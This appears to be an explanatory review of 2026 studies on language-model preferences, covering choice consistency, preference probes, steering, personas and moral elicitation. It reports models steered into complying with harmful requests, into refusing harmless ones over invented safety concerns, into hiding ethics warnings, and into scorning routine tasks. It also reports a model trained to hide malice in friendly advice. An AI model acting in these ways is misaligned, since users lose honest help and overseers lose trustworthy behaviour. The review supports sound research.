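For open models, researchers can avoid sampling noise by reading the probability of each answer directly from the model. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, did this in a study of risk. Twelve models had to choose, with a single token, between investment portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation, such as 5% with a standard deviation of 10% against 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The researchers typically couldn't see these probabilities for proprietary models, so they estimated them from repeated answers.

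The transitivity test measured how often a model that was more likely to choose portfolio A over B, and B over C, was also more likely to choose A over C. Random choices would pass half the time. The models had perfect or near-perfect scores. Noise has little effect on this measure, so a high score is better evidence of an orderly ranking than a low cycle rate is.

It is also much easier to be consistent on this task. Two numbers describe each portfolio completely, so a model that applies any fixed formula to them will rank every portfolio without a loop. A model has nothing comparable to use when weighing a kayak against a fall in global poverty.

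The models did worse on two other tests. When both labels stood for the same portfolio, a consistent chooser would split its probability evenly, but position often shifted the split. Buchanan and Foster also added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others in return and in risk. Nobody should want it, so it shouldn't affect the choice between the original two. Economists call this requirement the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The score compares the odds of a against b before and after the addition:

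score = 2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

D is the change in the logarithm of the odds, so a score of 1 means the odds stayed the same. Suppose a model favors a over b by 60% to 40%, or odds of 1.5, and adding the useless third option moves this to 80% to 20%, or odds of 4. The odds have grown by a factor of 2.67, so the score is 2/3.67, or about 0.54, though the model still favors a. If the split had moved to 45% against 55%, the score would have been higher, about 0.71, even though the model would now favor b. The order changes only when the two options were already close.

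This is roughly the pattern that Buchanan and Foster describe. The order of a model's preferences stays fairly stable, but their strength depends on which other options are offered. People have the same weakness, which shops exploit by stocking a decoy product that makes another one look better, so the finding is no reason to deny that the models have preferences. It is a reason not to take the distances between fitted utilities literally. If choice probabilities depend on the other options, so do those distances and any exchange rate calculated from them.

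### Improving one option

A low cycle rate means that a model's choices among a fixed list of outcomes are consistent. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tests whether they stay consistent when one of the outcomes is improved. The test builds on an argument by the philosopher Caspar Hare. If you prefer a horse to a kayak, you should also prefer a healthier horse to the kayak. Preferring the healthier horse to the ordinary one, the ordinary one to the kayak, and the kayak to the healthier horse would be a loop.

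The researchers selected outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list that involve a quality that varies by degree. Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote three worse and three better versions of each outcome, making a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle. The researchers told it to vary quality rather than quantity, for example by going from a poor generator to an excellent one instead of from one generator to five. Human reviewers marked 35 ladders for revision. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then checked all 146 ladders in three ways, and the experiment used the 100 that passed every check.

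Each of the 16 model configurations compared every step with 30 fixed statements from the same original list. It made each comparison 20 times, half with the options swapped. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement gives a curve of seven win rates, and each configuration has 3,000 curves. A curve passes if it never falls from one step to the next.

When the models directly compared two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. Yet only 59.5% of the curves passed, and the scores of individual configurations ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%. Ajayi and colleagues point out that, given the direct comparisons, the models can't have been confused about which step was better. They conclude that earlier researchers overstated how coherent models are.

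### What the strict test rewards

A curve can fail this test without containing a loop. If a model picks the ordinary horse over the kayak 20 times out of 20 and the healthier horse over the kayak 19 times out of 20, the curve fails, although the model clearly prefers both horses to the kayak. A loop would require the win rate to drop from above one half to below it. The paper's appendix defines several measures that would separate serious reversals from trivial ones, such as counting only the statistically reliable drops, but gives no results for them.

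The test is also easy to pass for the wrong reasons:

| Win rates from step 1 to step 7 | Result | Behavior behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | Pass | Switches to the ladder's option once it is good enough |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Pass | Prefers the ladder's option however bad it is |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Pass | Answers "A" every time |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1, 0.95 | Fail | Responds to nearly every improvement |

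A model that always answered "A" would score 100%, well above every model in the study. The second row is perfectly coherent, because someone may prefer even a bad horse to an asteroid strike. But the curve is flat only because the options are so far apart, and it doesn't show whether the model responds to improvements.

Small errors lower the score sharply. Suppose a model prefers the ladder's option at every step, but each step has a 5% chance of a stray result that lowers the win rate. A curve fails if a stray result follows a normal one, so only about 74% of the model's curves will pass. With a 10% chance, about 54% will. The average score of 59.5% lies between these figures, so an error rate below 10% per step could produce it.

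Ajayi and colleagues, though, set the temperature to 0, at which a model gives nearly the same answer every time it sees the same prompt. A stray result in their experiment would therefore come from something in the wording of that comparison, not from chance, and would recur if they repeated the prompt. This would be an inconsistency, but a shallower one than a conflict between values.

The gap between 97.3% and 59.5% arises partly because the higher figure is based on single answers and the lower one on whole curves, which can fail because of one mistake. If we count a direct-comparison success only when a model got every pair of steps on a ladder right in both orders, the success rate falls to 817 out of 1,500, or 54%. For the largest GPT-5.4 model, however, some of the gap remains. With reasoning switched on, so that it wrote out its thinking before answering, it made no mistakes on 85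 of the 100 ladders, but only 58.6% of its curves passed. It evidently could rank the steps correctly, but often failed to apply that ranking when comparing them with something else.

Ajayi and colleagues expected some readers to find their test too strict, so they added two others. One finds the curve that best fits the observed win rates without reversing direction, and measures how much of the variation it explains. The average was 93%. Random points would also score fairly well, because the method keeps the better of a rising and a falling fit, but they would average at most about 53%. Most failures on the original test are therefore small departures from a smooth trend.

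The other is the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which uses the individual answers to check whether the model chose the ladder's option reliably more often at higher steps. It found such a trend in 77.2% of the curves. The test treats the 20 answers to each comparison as independent, but at a temperature of 0 they are nearly copies of two answers, one for each order of the options, so it probably finds significant trends too easily.

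A flat curve passes the strict test but can't pass the trend test, and the two scores are negatively correlated across the 16 configurations (−0.54). Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest strict score, 80.1%, and the lowest share of curves with a detectable trend, 58.0%. Its average win rate also hardly changes from the bottom of the ladders to the top. So part of its lead on the strict test comes from choices that no improvement on the ladder was large enough to change.

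The ladders may explain some of the failures. GPT-5.5 checked whether each step changed only the intended quality, and 9 of the 146 ladders passed outright. The verdict was inconclusive for 115, which Ajayi and colleagues kept unless they failed another check. If a better version of an outcome also changes something else, a model could reasonably rank it lower in some comparisons. Models may also be unable to tell some neighboring steps apart, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge.

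They argue that noise can't be the whole explanation because it would affect all subjects equally, whereas the models did much worse on personal freedom and religion (38% and 40% without reasoning) than on life and species (68%). But noise affects close comparisons most, and if outcomes about life and species usually win or lose by a wide margin, their curves will be flat and pass easily. The comparison also uses very few ladders: three for personal freedom, one for religion and four for life and species.

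The study gives good evidence that models apply their rankings unevenly when the wording of an outcome changes. It gives much weaker evidence that they have no stable ranking, because the strict score doesn't distinguish a reversal of preference from a dip of one answer in twenty.

### Size, post-training and reasoning

Capability scores combine several things that could each make a model more consistent. A model might have more parameters, better post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), or the ability to reason before it answers. Ajayi and colleagues tested six models with reasoning both off and on, which makes it possible to look at these causes separately:

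| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off | Reasoning on | Curves with a detectable upward trend, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
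| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

The most direct comparison of size is among the GPT-5.4 models, where Mini, the middle one, does best on the strict test in both conditions. Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3B, which are tiny by current standards, score 60.0% and 58.2%, about the same as GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues infer that coherence doesn't depend mainly on size. They also suggest, without testing it, that distillation (training a small model on a larger one's output) may make the small model more coherent.

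The paper's own data also show a trend with size. When the GPT-5.4 models directly compared two steps of one ladder without reasoning, Nano was right 95.8% of the time, Mini 98.4% and Standard 99.0%. With reasoning, the figures were 98.5%, 99.2% and 99.4%. Ministral-3B scored only 90.8%. Bigger models are therefore more consistent on this simpler measure, and the trend fails only on the other measure, which a flat curve can pass.

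None of the models Mazeika and colleagues tested reasons before answering, so reasoning can't explain the original trend. Seven of them are Qwen2.5 models from the same developer and generation, ranging from half a billion to 72 billion parameters. A trend within that family would be better evidence about the effect of size than a trend across companies, but the paper gives correlations only for all the models together.

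Reasoning raises the strict score by 33 points for GPT-5.4 Nano, 20 for Mini and 17 for Standard. Other models change less, with Opus 4.6 gaining four points, Nemotron-3-Super gaining two and GLM-4.5 losing nine. The evidence that reasoning makes models more coherent therefore comes mostly from one family. With reasoning on, the GPT-5.4 models were limited to 150 to 200 output tokens and the others to 3,000. If the limit covered the reasoning as well as the answer, the GPT-5.4 models could write only a short paragraph in total.

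In all six models, reasoning also reduced the share of curves with a detectable upward trend. We would expect this if reasoning led models to make the same choice at every step in more comparisons, which would raise the strict score without making them more responsive to improvements.

A further test suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Ajayi and colleagues used part of each model's choices to predict the rest, based on the step on the ladder and the opposing statement. They then shuffled the steps and measured how much accuracy the predictions lost. Turning reasoning on increased this loss for four of the six models, including Nano and Standard, and reduced it for Mini and Nemotron. So Nano's and Standard's choices seem to have become both firmer and more closely tied to the quality of the option.

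Wang and colleagues' data can't separate the effect of capability from that of reasoning, because the two rise together in their set of models. No model with an index score of 23 or below reasons, and every model with a score of 47 or above does. The reasoning models had much smaller position biases on average (101 Elo points against 417 on GDPval), so some of the apparent effect of capability may come from reasoning, which gives a model time to consider both options. The cycle rate on Quora is also about as closely related to a model's release date (−0.69) as to its capability (−0.67), and newer models differ from older ones in size, training data, post-training and reasoning.

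The base version of GLM-4.5, which has had no assistant training, passed the strict test on only 10.1% of its curves, against 79.5% for the post-trained version without reasoning. This gap does not by itself show that post-training creates coherence, because the researchers scored the base model from its exact answer probabilities and the other models from the answers they gave. Answers at temperature 0 hide small differences in probability, so a shift from 90% to 88% would leave the win rate unchanged, but would count as a fall if scored from exact probabilities.

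The base model's other results fit this explanation. A curve that never reverses direction explained 96% of the variation in its win rates, one of the highest figures in the study, and 87.4% of its curves had a significant upward trend. In the appendix, the base model's trend is described as running in the wrong direction, but this seems inconsistent with a test that detects only upward trends. More probably, its curves rise steadily apart from many tiny dips. If so, the base model already responds to improvements before any assistant training, and post-training mostly makes its choices firmer.

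Buchanan and Foster show more directly that training can create a preference. They fine-tuned an open model toward preset levels of risk tolerance, and its choices between portfolios then closely matched those levels. Developers can thus give a model a consistent attitude to risk without making it larger. Neither of the other 2026 studies varied post-training in this controlled way, and Wang and colleagues had no base models to compare.

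None of these studies covers the leading companies' most capable models as of October 2026, nearly all of which reason before they answer. The most capable models that Ajayi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues tested, such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, date from early 2026. Ajayi and colleagues used the newer GPT-5.5 only to check their ladders, and Buchanan and Foster left out reasoning models entirely. Testing each of the newer models with reasoning on and off, over several sizes of one family and with repeated answers in both orders, would show whether the rankings themselves are still improving or whether models are only expressing them more firmly.

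## What probes for preferences find inside a model

A better questionnaire can show how orderly a model's choices are, but not what inside the model produces them. Probes can get closer to that. Two teams have predicted a model's utilities from its activations, and one has used the same activations to change what the model chooses. There is disagreement about whether such a probe detects an evaluation or a description of the outcome that happens to predict the evaluation. An evaluation could belong to the model, to the character the model is playing, or to the people who wrote its training text.

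### Reading one outcome at a time

Mazeika and colleagues gave their probes one outcome at a time, without asking the model to choose. Probes on the best layer predicted choices between pairs of outcomes more accurately in larger models, and in the largest they were nearly as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the choices. Probes on later layers were also more accurate than those on earlier ones. The researchers conclude that the value systems are "emergent internal representations" as well as a pattern in the answers.

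The result suggests that a large model's activations contain most of the information needed to predict its ranking of outcomes, even when nobody is asking it to choose. But that information could be just an ordinary description of each outcome. Suppose the activations encode how much money an outcome involves, how many people die in it and whether it concerns an animal. A probe could predict the utilities quite well from a weighted sum of these features, much as an estate agent can predict a house's price from its floor area and street. The probe could therefore succeed even if the activations didn't encode the utilities themselves.

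The trend with size has a similar explanation. Larger models represent what they read in more detail, so a probe has more information to use. Their choices are also less noisy, which makes the utilities easier to predict.

A probe can also memorize the utilities it was trained on. The questionnaire has 500 outcomes, and each one produces thousands of activations, so a linear probe has more weights than outcomes and can usually reproduce any list of 500 utilities exactly, even random numbers. If the test pairs are new but the probe saw their outcomes in training, it can match the direct fit by memorizing utilities. Testing the probe on new outcomes is more informative. In their description of the probes, Mazeika and colleagues don't say which test they used.

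### A probe for choices between tasks

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, try to distinguish evaluation from description. In their example, a model might represent ice cream as cold (a description) or as good (an evaluation). They look for three signs that a representation is evaluative: altering it changes the model's choices, it changes when the model's preferences do, and it means the same thing for objects that have little else in common.

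Gilg and colleagues had two open models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between tasks. The 6,000 tasks included real requests to ChatGPT, simple instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and requests that set one value against another. Each time, the model was given two tasks and completed the one it chose. From these choices, the researchers fitted a utility for each task. They then gave the model each task by itself and recorded its activations at the end of the user's message, before any reply.

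Gemma has 5,376 activations per token at each layer, and the training set had 5,000 tasks, so an ordinary regression could match the training utilities perfectly, noise included. Gilg and colleagues used ridge regression, which guards against this. It picks the weights w and the constant b that minimize

Σ (uᵢ − w·aᵢ − b)² + α‖w‖²

Here uᵢ is the fitted utility of task i and aᵢ is its list of activations. The first part measures the errors. The second part penalizes large weights, so a weight has to improve the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty, whose size α sets. The choice of α made little difference, since the correlation on validation tasks stayed between 0.862 and 0.870 as α rose from 1,000 to about 21,500.

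To test the probe, they compared its predictions with utilities from a separate round of choices among new tasks. They also sorted the tasks into 14 topics, such as math, coding and fiction, trained the probe on 13 of them and tested it on the one left out.

| Correlation between predicted and fitted utilities | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks, familiar topics | 0.867 | 0.943 |
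| New tasks, unseen topic | 0.834 | 0.872 |

The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, is 75% on familiar topics and 70% on unseen ones for Gemma. For Qwen, it falls from 89% to 76%. A probe that had only memorized examples or learned that Gemma likes fiction couldn't have produced these results.

A more general description could still do so. Topics overlap, so a probe that learned from questions about security and law that the model avoids wrongdoing would also give low scores to openly harmful requests, even if its training data left out that topic. The correlation pools predictions across all topics, so much of a probe's score comes from putting whole topics in the right order.

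As a control, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe to predict the same utilities from the output of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers summarizing its content. This encoder makes no choices, so its output should mainly describe the tasks. The probes on Gemma and Qwen had higher correlations and predicted a larger share of choices, and the gap was wider on unseen topics. This is evidence that the activations contain something beyond the encoder's description. But Gemma and Qwen have 27 and 122 billion parameters and the encoder has 8 billion, so the larger models may just describe the tasks better. Training a probe on one large model's activations to predict another large model's choices would help test this. If the activations also reflect how each model evaluates the tasks, its own activations should predict its choices best.

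### Pushing the activations

Gilg and colleagues call their probe's direction the preference vector. Researchers steer a model by adding such a direction to its activations while it runs. Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma two tasks, added the preference vector at layer 23 over the words of one task, and subtracted it over the words of the other. They limited the size of these changes to 6% of the average length of the activations, because larger changes made the output less coherent.

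Gemma's probability of choosing a task rose from about 1% with the strongest push against it to about 99% with the strongest push toward it. The two figures are nearly the same result, because every push toward one task was also a push against the other. Pushes of the same size in a random direction had no effect, so the steering wasn't just garbling the text. Steering worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other harmless. Gilg and colleagues chose the 6% limit after seeing these results, and 38 of the 150 test pairs included a task they had used for calibration, but an effect this large is unlikely to depend on either.

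Pushing on a single task had about half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, pushing one down could reliably make Gemma reject it, but pushing one up made Gemma only a little more likely to choose it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma already rates most harmless tasks near the top.

The vector also affected requests that didn't involve a choice. A push of 5% in the positive direction raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. The same push in the negative direction made it refuse harmless requests and cite invented safety concerns. In another test, the prompt hid an ethical problem in a routine business request, such as a chief financial officer's email tipping off a friend about an acquisition. A positive push on the problematic words suppressed the warning Gemma would otherwise have given. When the researchers replaced the problem with a routine detail and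 applied a negative push to that detail, Gemma reported a nonexistent problem 49% of the time, compared with 2% when they applied the push to a neutral passage elsewhere.

The direction can control choices, at least in Gemma, but the evidence suggests that Gemma doesn't ordinarily depend on it. Gilg and colleagues erased the preference vector from the activations of every token and had Gemma choose again. Between 98% and 99% of choices stayed the same, even when they erased it at layer 23, where steering works best. Erasing a random direction left only 75% to 96% unchanged. They suggest that the choice relies on many directions, some of which a random one may disturb. They also say that one direction out of 5,376 could be too small a part of the activations for its removal to matter.

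These results are compatible because pushing on a vector can change a model's output even if the model doesn't normally use that vector to produce it. Elazar and colleagues found something similar for phrase boundaries in BERT, which a probe could detect but whose removal left BERT's predictions intact. The preference vector differs in that pushing on it does change the output.

Repeated erasure also showed that the vector isn't the only direction that predicts choices. After removing it, Gilg and colleagues trained a new probe, which predicted utilities almost as well for familiar topics but much worse for unseen ones. The first direction therefore seems to carry what the topics have in common, while later ones seem to carry mostly topic-specific details.

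Steering failed on Qwen, even though its probe predicted utilities better than Gemma's did. A push of 5% moved choices by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 on Gemma, and pushes up to 40 times larger moved them by no more than 17 points. The Qwen test was a small pilot with ten pairs of tasks. Qwen is also a mixture-of-experts model, in which only part of the network processes each token, and researchers have found such models harder to steer. Still, the causal evidence so far comes from one model, and the failure on Qwen shows that a probe's accuracy guarantees little about what the model uses.

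### Changing what the model prefers

If a probe detects evaluation, its score for the same task should change when the model's preferences change. Gilg and colleagues put instructions such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" before the tasks. On tasks about cheese, the change in the probe's score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often the model chose them.

A probe could pass this test by matching a word in the instruction to a word in the task. Gilg and colleagues therefore tested conflicting preferences, such as by giving a math problem about cheese to a model told that it loves cheese and finds math tedious. They didn't tell the model which preference should win, and the correlation was still between 0.86 and 0.88. In another test, they wrote ten-sentence biographies that differed in one sentence, which gave the character either a fascination with a subject or a dislike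 of it. Of 50 tasks, the one about that subject had the largest change in score in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

In the most demanding case, Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests, wrote a harmless version of each on the same topic, and supplied a reply that carried out the request. They read the probe at the end of the reply. With no special instruction, harmful conversations scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones on average. When they told Gemma that it was Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty and finds helpfulness disgusting, the harmful conversations scored 1.15 higher.

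| Average score of harmful minus harmless conversations | Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The encoder received the same conversations, including the instruction, and its score kept the same sign. Gilg and colleagues take this as direct evidence that description alone doesn't explain the reversal. It also rules out the idea that the preference vector only detects harmful content.

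But the encoder's score did move, by about two-fifths as much as Gemma's. And the reversal appeared in only one of the four cases Gilg and colleagues tested. When they read the probe at the end of the user's message, or used Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless requests narrowed without changing sign. The encoder even separated harmful from harmless requests better than the preference vector did at the end of the user's message. They acknowledge that the encoder's probe probably captures some evaluation too, since they trained it on the same utilities.

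### Good, endorsed or merely expected

The probe was trained on choices between tasks, but it also separates true statements from false ones. Gilg and colleagues tested it on 500 of each, all about facts that both models answered correctly in all three tries. True statements scored higher on average, by about 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random true statement outscores a random false one 91% of the time on Gemma and 82% of the time on Qwen.

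Nobody trained the probe on truth, so the result needs an explanation, and there are at least three candidates.

The vector might represent a general sense of good and bad, in which a true statement is good because it is true and a poem is good because it is fun to write. It would then show the third of Gilg and colleagues' signs, which is having a single meaning across objects with little in common. They also cite Lu, Song and Wang (2025), who found a direction in another Qwen model that controlled the model's judgments of value, sentiment and truth.

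Alternatively, the vector might represent what the assistant would endorse. Developers train assistants to state facts correctly and refuse harmful requests, so truth and harmlessness would both score highly even if the model had no broader idea of goodness. The effect of personas suggests that the vector would have to represent what the model's current character endorses. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma that it was a compulsive liar, the difference in score between true and false statements went from +1.9 to −1.84. The persona doesn't change which statements are true, so the vector can't be a plain truth direction. Qwen's scores for political statements similarly changed sign between a Democratic and a Republican persona.

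The third possibility is that truth and preference share a confound, such as how expected a text is. After a question, a true answer is usually more likely than a false one. A task the assistant would happily take on is also more likely to be followed by a reply that carries it out. False statements become likely for a liar, and harmful replies become likely for Damien Kross. A direction that tracks how expected a text is would therefore reverse in much the same cases as one that tracks how good it is.

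The encoder makes this worry harder to dismiss. It was competitive with the preference vector at separating true from false, and its scores also changed sign when the instruction was to lie. Since the encoder only summarizes text, a score can reverse under a persona without any preference behind it. Gilg and colleagues reasonably take the same result to show that the encoder is a strong baseline, which makes its failure to reverse on harmful conversations more informative.

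Steering doesn't settle the question either, because if the vector marks a task as the likely subject of the reply, increasing it over one task will also make the model pick that task. Open-ended prompts give slightly better evidence. With a strong negative push, Gemma refused harmless requests on safety grounds and rated its willingness at 0 out of 10. With a strong positive push, it asserted preferences of its own, refused work as beneath it, and rated its willingness at 12 out of 10. If steering only made everything in the prompt seem more expected, one wouldn't predict disdain for a routine task. The disdain looks more like a change of attitude, though these are a few selected examples.

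Of the three explanations, endorsement by the current character fits the most results. One could test it against expectedness with texts for which the two explanations predict different results, such as a predictable task that the character dislikes and a surprising one that it would love.

### From one persona to another

Gilg and colleagues also tested whether a probe trained on the default assistant can predict the preferences of other characters. They wrote instructions for six: an AI that believes it has subjective experience, a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, and an evil character named Damien Kross. For each character, they collected new choices and fitted new utilities. They then applied the assistant's probe to Gemma's activations while it played that character.

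If the probe could only reproduce the assistant's ranking, its predictions would match another character's preferences no better than the assistant's own utilities do. For the evil persona, that baseline is a correlation of −0.146, but the probe's predictions reached +0.243. The probe beat the baseline for every persona. Gilg and colleagues also trained a probe on each of the seven characters and tested it on the other six, and the probes beat the baseline in all 42 combinations.

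The assistant's vector also steered the other personas. Averaged over the six, contrastive pushes moved the probability of choosing a task from about 5% to about 95%. Steering with the vector could even make the evil persona pick a harmless task over a harmful one, against its instructions. This is good evidence that the vector doesn't just make the model follow its instructions more closely.

So the personas share something, but a correlation of +0.243 is weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. The average correlation over all the combinations is about 0.44, which accounts for about 19%. Gilg and colleagues also report that, in the 30 combinations that leave out the assistant, a probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the preferences of the character it was trained on, and 0.43 with those of the character whose activations it was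 applied to. For instance, a probe trained on the mathematician and applied to the slacker would typically make predictions closer to the mathematician's preferences than to the slacker's.

Training the probe on several personas reduces this problem. With the number of tasks fixed at 2,000, the probe's average correlation on a persona it had not seen rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four. Several personas evidently share a direction, and a probe trained on one persona finds a mixture of that direction and the persona's own tastes.

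The results are less clear when developers build the character into the model's weights. For a set of Llama-3.1-8B models that other researchers had fine-tuned to be sarcastic, poetic, remorseful and so on, the probe for the original model again beat the baseline. One of these models was trained to hide malice in helpful-sounding advice, and its results resembled those of the evil persona. Its utilities correlated at −0.14 with the original model's utilities and at 0.25 with the probe's predictions. But when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, the assistant probe's predictions correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist probe's predictions correlated at +0.05 with the assistant's. Each probe did well on the model it came from (0.94 for the assistant and 0.71 for the sadist). Fine-tuning may have given Qwen a separate set of preferences, or this one training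 recipe may have been unusual.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* calls the representation "largely shared across personas" in the abstract listed by ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. In the paper's discussion, Gilg and colleagues write more cautiously that personas reuse some internal representations for preferences and that these don't explain all the variance. The weaker wording fits the correlations better. "Largely shared" reasonably summarizes the steering results on Gemma, but not how well the probes predict, and the sadist experiment contradicts it.

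### Playing a politician

Llama 3.3 70B's simulations of politicians also show that one model can produce several sets of utilities. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 150 proposals for American policy, such as abolishing the federal death penalty, and fitted utilities for more than 30 politicians and party averages. When they plotted these with the language models' own utilities, the main axis of difference ran from political left to right, and most of the language models sat close together.

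Mazeika and colleagues used the simulated politicians as reference points for locating the models' own politics. But the simulations also make it harder to claim that a fitted utility function is the model's value system, because the same weights produce the utilities of both a simulated Joe Biden and a simulated Donald Trump. Nobody would say that Llama has both men's values. It has learned enough about each man to answer as he might, and a probe trained on those answers would probably find directions in the activations that predict them.

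A historian can represent Napoleon's values in great detail without sharing them. If we scanned her brain and found a pattern that predicted which of two treaties Napoleon would have preferred, we would have found her knowledge of Napoleon. We would attribute the values to her only if the pattern also guided her own choices. A method actor playing Napoleon is a harder case, because Napoleon's preferences guide his movements on stage, within limits set by the actor's own preferences.

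The default assistant's values have a better claim to count than the simulated Biden's, since the assistant is the character that answers when nobody asks for another. Adding the instruction "You are a helpful assistant" made almost no difference to Gemma's utilities, which had a correlation of 0.975 with those it gave without the instruction. But the assistant is also a character that developers trained the model to play, and Gilg and colleagues found little sign that it has a special status inside Gemma. If the assistant were a single agent underlying every persona, with preferences that showed through each of them, probe predictions for other personas should lean toward its preferences in particular. After adjusting for the character the probe was trained on and the one it was reading, the predictions leaned most toward the mathematician's preferences, with the assistant's second and two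 others' close behind.

This favors attributing preferences to personas instead of to the network that produces them. Gilg and colleagues draw the same conclusion about welfare, arguing that if having interests requires broadly consistent preferences, a persona is a better candidate for having them than a model is. They don't claim that either is conscious.

Their experiments can't yet distinguish having a value from knowing about one, because their persona instructions all assign the preferences to the character the model is playing. A useful variation would assign them to somebody else. Suppose the prompt mentions that the user's neighbor hates cheese, and then asks for a poem about cheese. If the probe's score for the poem still fell, the vector would be tracking the preferences of whoever the text is about. If the score fell only when the instruction said "You hate cheese", the vector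 would be tied to the character that makes the choices, which is much closer to having a value than to knowing about one.

### Moral judgments without labels

A probe for preferences needs the model's choices as labels, so any doubts about what those choices mean also apply to the probe. Researchers have also looked for moral content without labels, much as CCS looks for truth. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) uses internal coherence maximization (ICM). ICM uses the probabilities a model gives to words instead of probing its activations, but it is also meant to recover what the model already contains.

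ICM starts with a list of unlabeled claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and searches for the set of true-or-false labels that gets the highest score:

score = Σ ln P(labelᵢ | claimᵢ and all the other labeled claims) − penalty for contradictions

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label from the rest. If the labels follow a pattern the model recognizes, it might predict each one with a probability of 0.9, and each would add ln(0.9), or about −0.1, to the sum. If the labels are random, the probability stays near 0.5 and each adds about −0.7. Over 2,024 claims, the total is about −213 for the patterned labels and −1,403 for the random ones. The penalty applies to labels that can't all be right, such as calling A better than B and B better than A.

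Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the search begins with random labels for a few claims. It then repeatedly proposes a label for another claim, or a new label for an old one, fixes any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, so that it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre set of labels. Researchers can then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

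Alizadeh and colleagues applied ICM to four models that had no assistant training: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and OLMo2 13B. On 2,024 claims from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments, the ICM labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. When asked directly, the 70-billion-parameter Llama was about 75% accurate, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama did little better than guessing. ICM was also more accurate than the chat versions of the models, and fine-tuning on its labels worked about as well as fine-tuning on human labels.

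The ETHICS benchmark sorts questions by moral framework, and accuracy rose more on everyday morality than on utilitarian questions, which ask the model to pick the more pleasant of two experiences. On everyday morality, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% for the smaller Llama and from 67% to 96% for Mistral. On utilitarian questions, it rose from 52% to 60% for the smaller Llama and from 49% to 60% for Mistral.

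Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that models have a latent capacity for moral reasoning before assistant training. The results show that these models have learned a good deal about morality from text. But accuracy here means agreement with human judgments, which for ETHICS came largely from English-speaking crowd workers in the United States, Canada and Britain. A model that represented those judgments accurately would score just as well even if they had no influence on its own preferences. The prompt also ends with "I think this Claim is", and for a model without assistant training, the "I" is whoever would plausibly have written that sentence.

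The search for coherence can't correct this. A strict Victorian's moral opinions predict one another, and so do a modern liberal's. Either set of labels could therefore score well, and ICM will settle on whichever pattern is easiest for the model to recognize. Alizadeh and colleagues note that the method appears to work only when the concept is already salient to the model, and Farquhar and colleagues made a similar point about CCS. For morality, the most salient pattern is very likely common opinion.

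A third test shows how easily knowledge and values get mixed up. Alizadeh and colleagues combined 38 statements about human rights with 213 social groups, and counted it as a biased answer when a model denied that a group had a right. The untrained models made such errors 12% of the time, their chat versions 10% and ICM 4%. But many of the statements describe the world, such as the statement that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country and return to it. A model that labels this false may be stating a fact about North Korea, not a view that its people deserve less freedom. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, all the models made far fewer errors.

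The labels ICM recovers in these experiments are therefore best described as human moral opinion. The scoring could hardly show anything else, because it would count labels as mistakes if they matched the model's values but not the crowd's. Running ICM on a model whose choices are known to depart from common opinion, such as Gilg and colleagues' sadistic Qwen, would be more informative. If the labels still matched the crowd workers' judgments, ICM would be recovering the model's knowledge of morality. If they matched the model's choices instead, ICM would have found something closer to the model's own values.

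## Whether fitted utilities predict behavior outside the questionnaire

A ranking of outcomes that belongs to a model, and isn't just its knowledge of common opinion, should also affect what the model does when nobody asks it to rank anything. If the forced-choice format produced the ranking instead, fitted utilities should predict much less once the task changes from choosing to acting. Most of the evidence so far can't distinguish these possibilities because it comes from asking models for their preferences. This includes the open-ended questions, on which the largest models named their highest-utility option over 60% of the time. More recent experiments look at how well models write, what they advise and when they refuse.

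### Working for a preferred outcome

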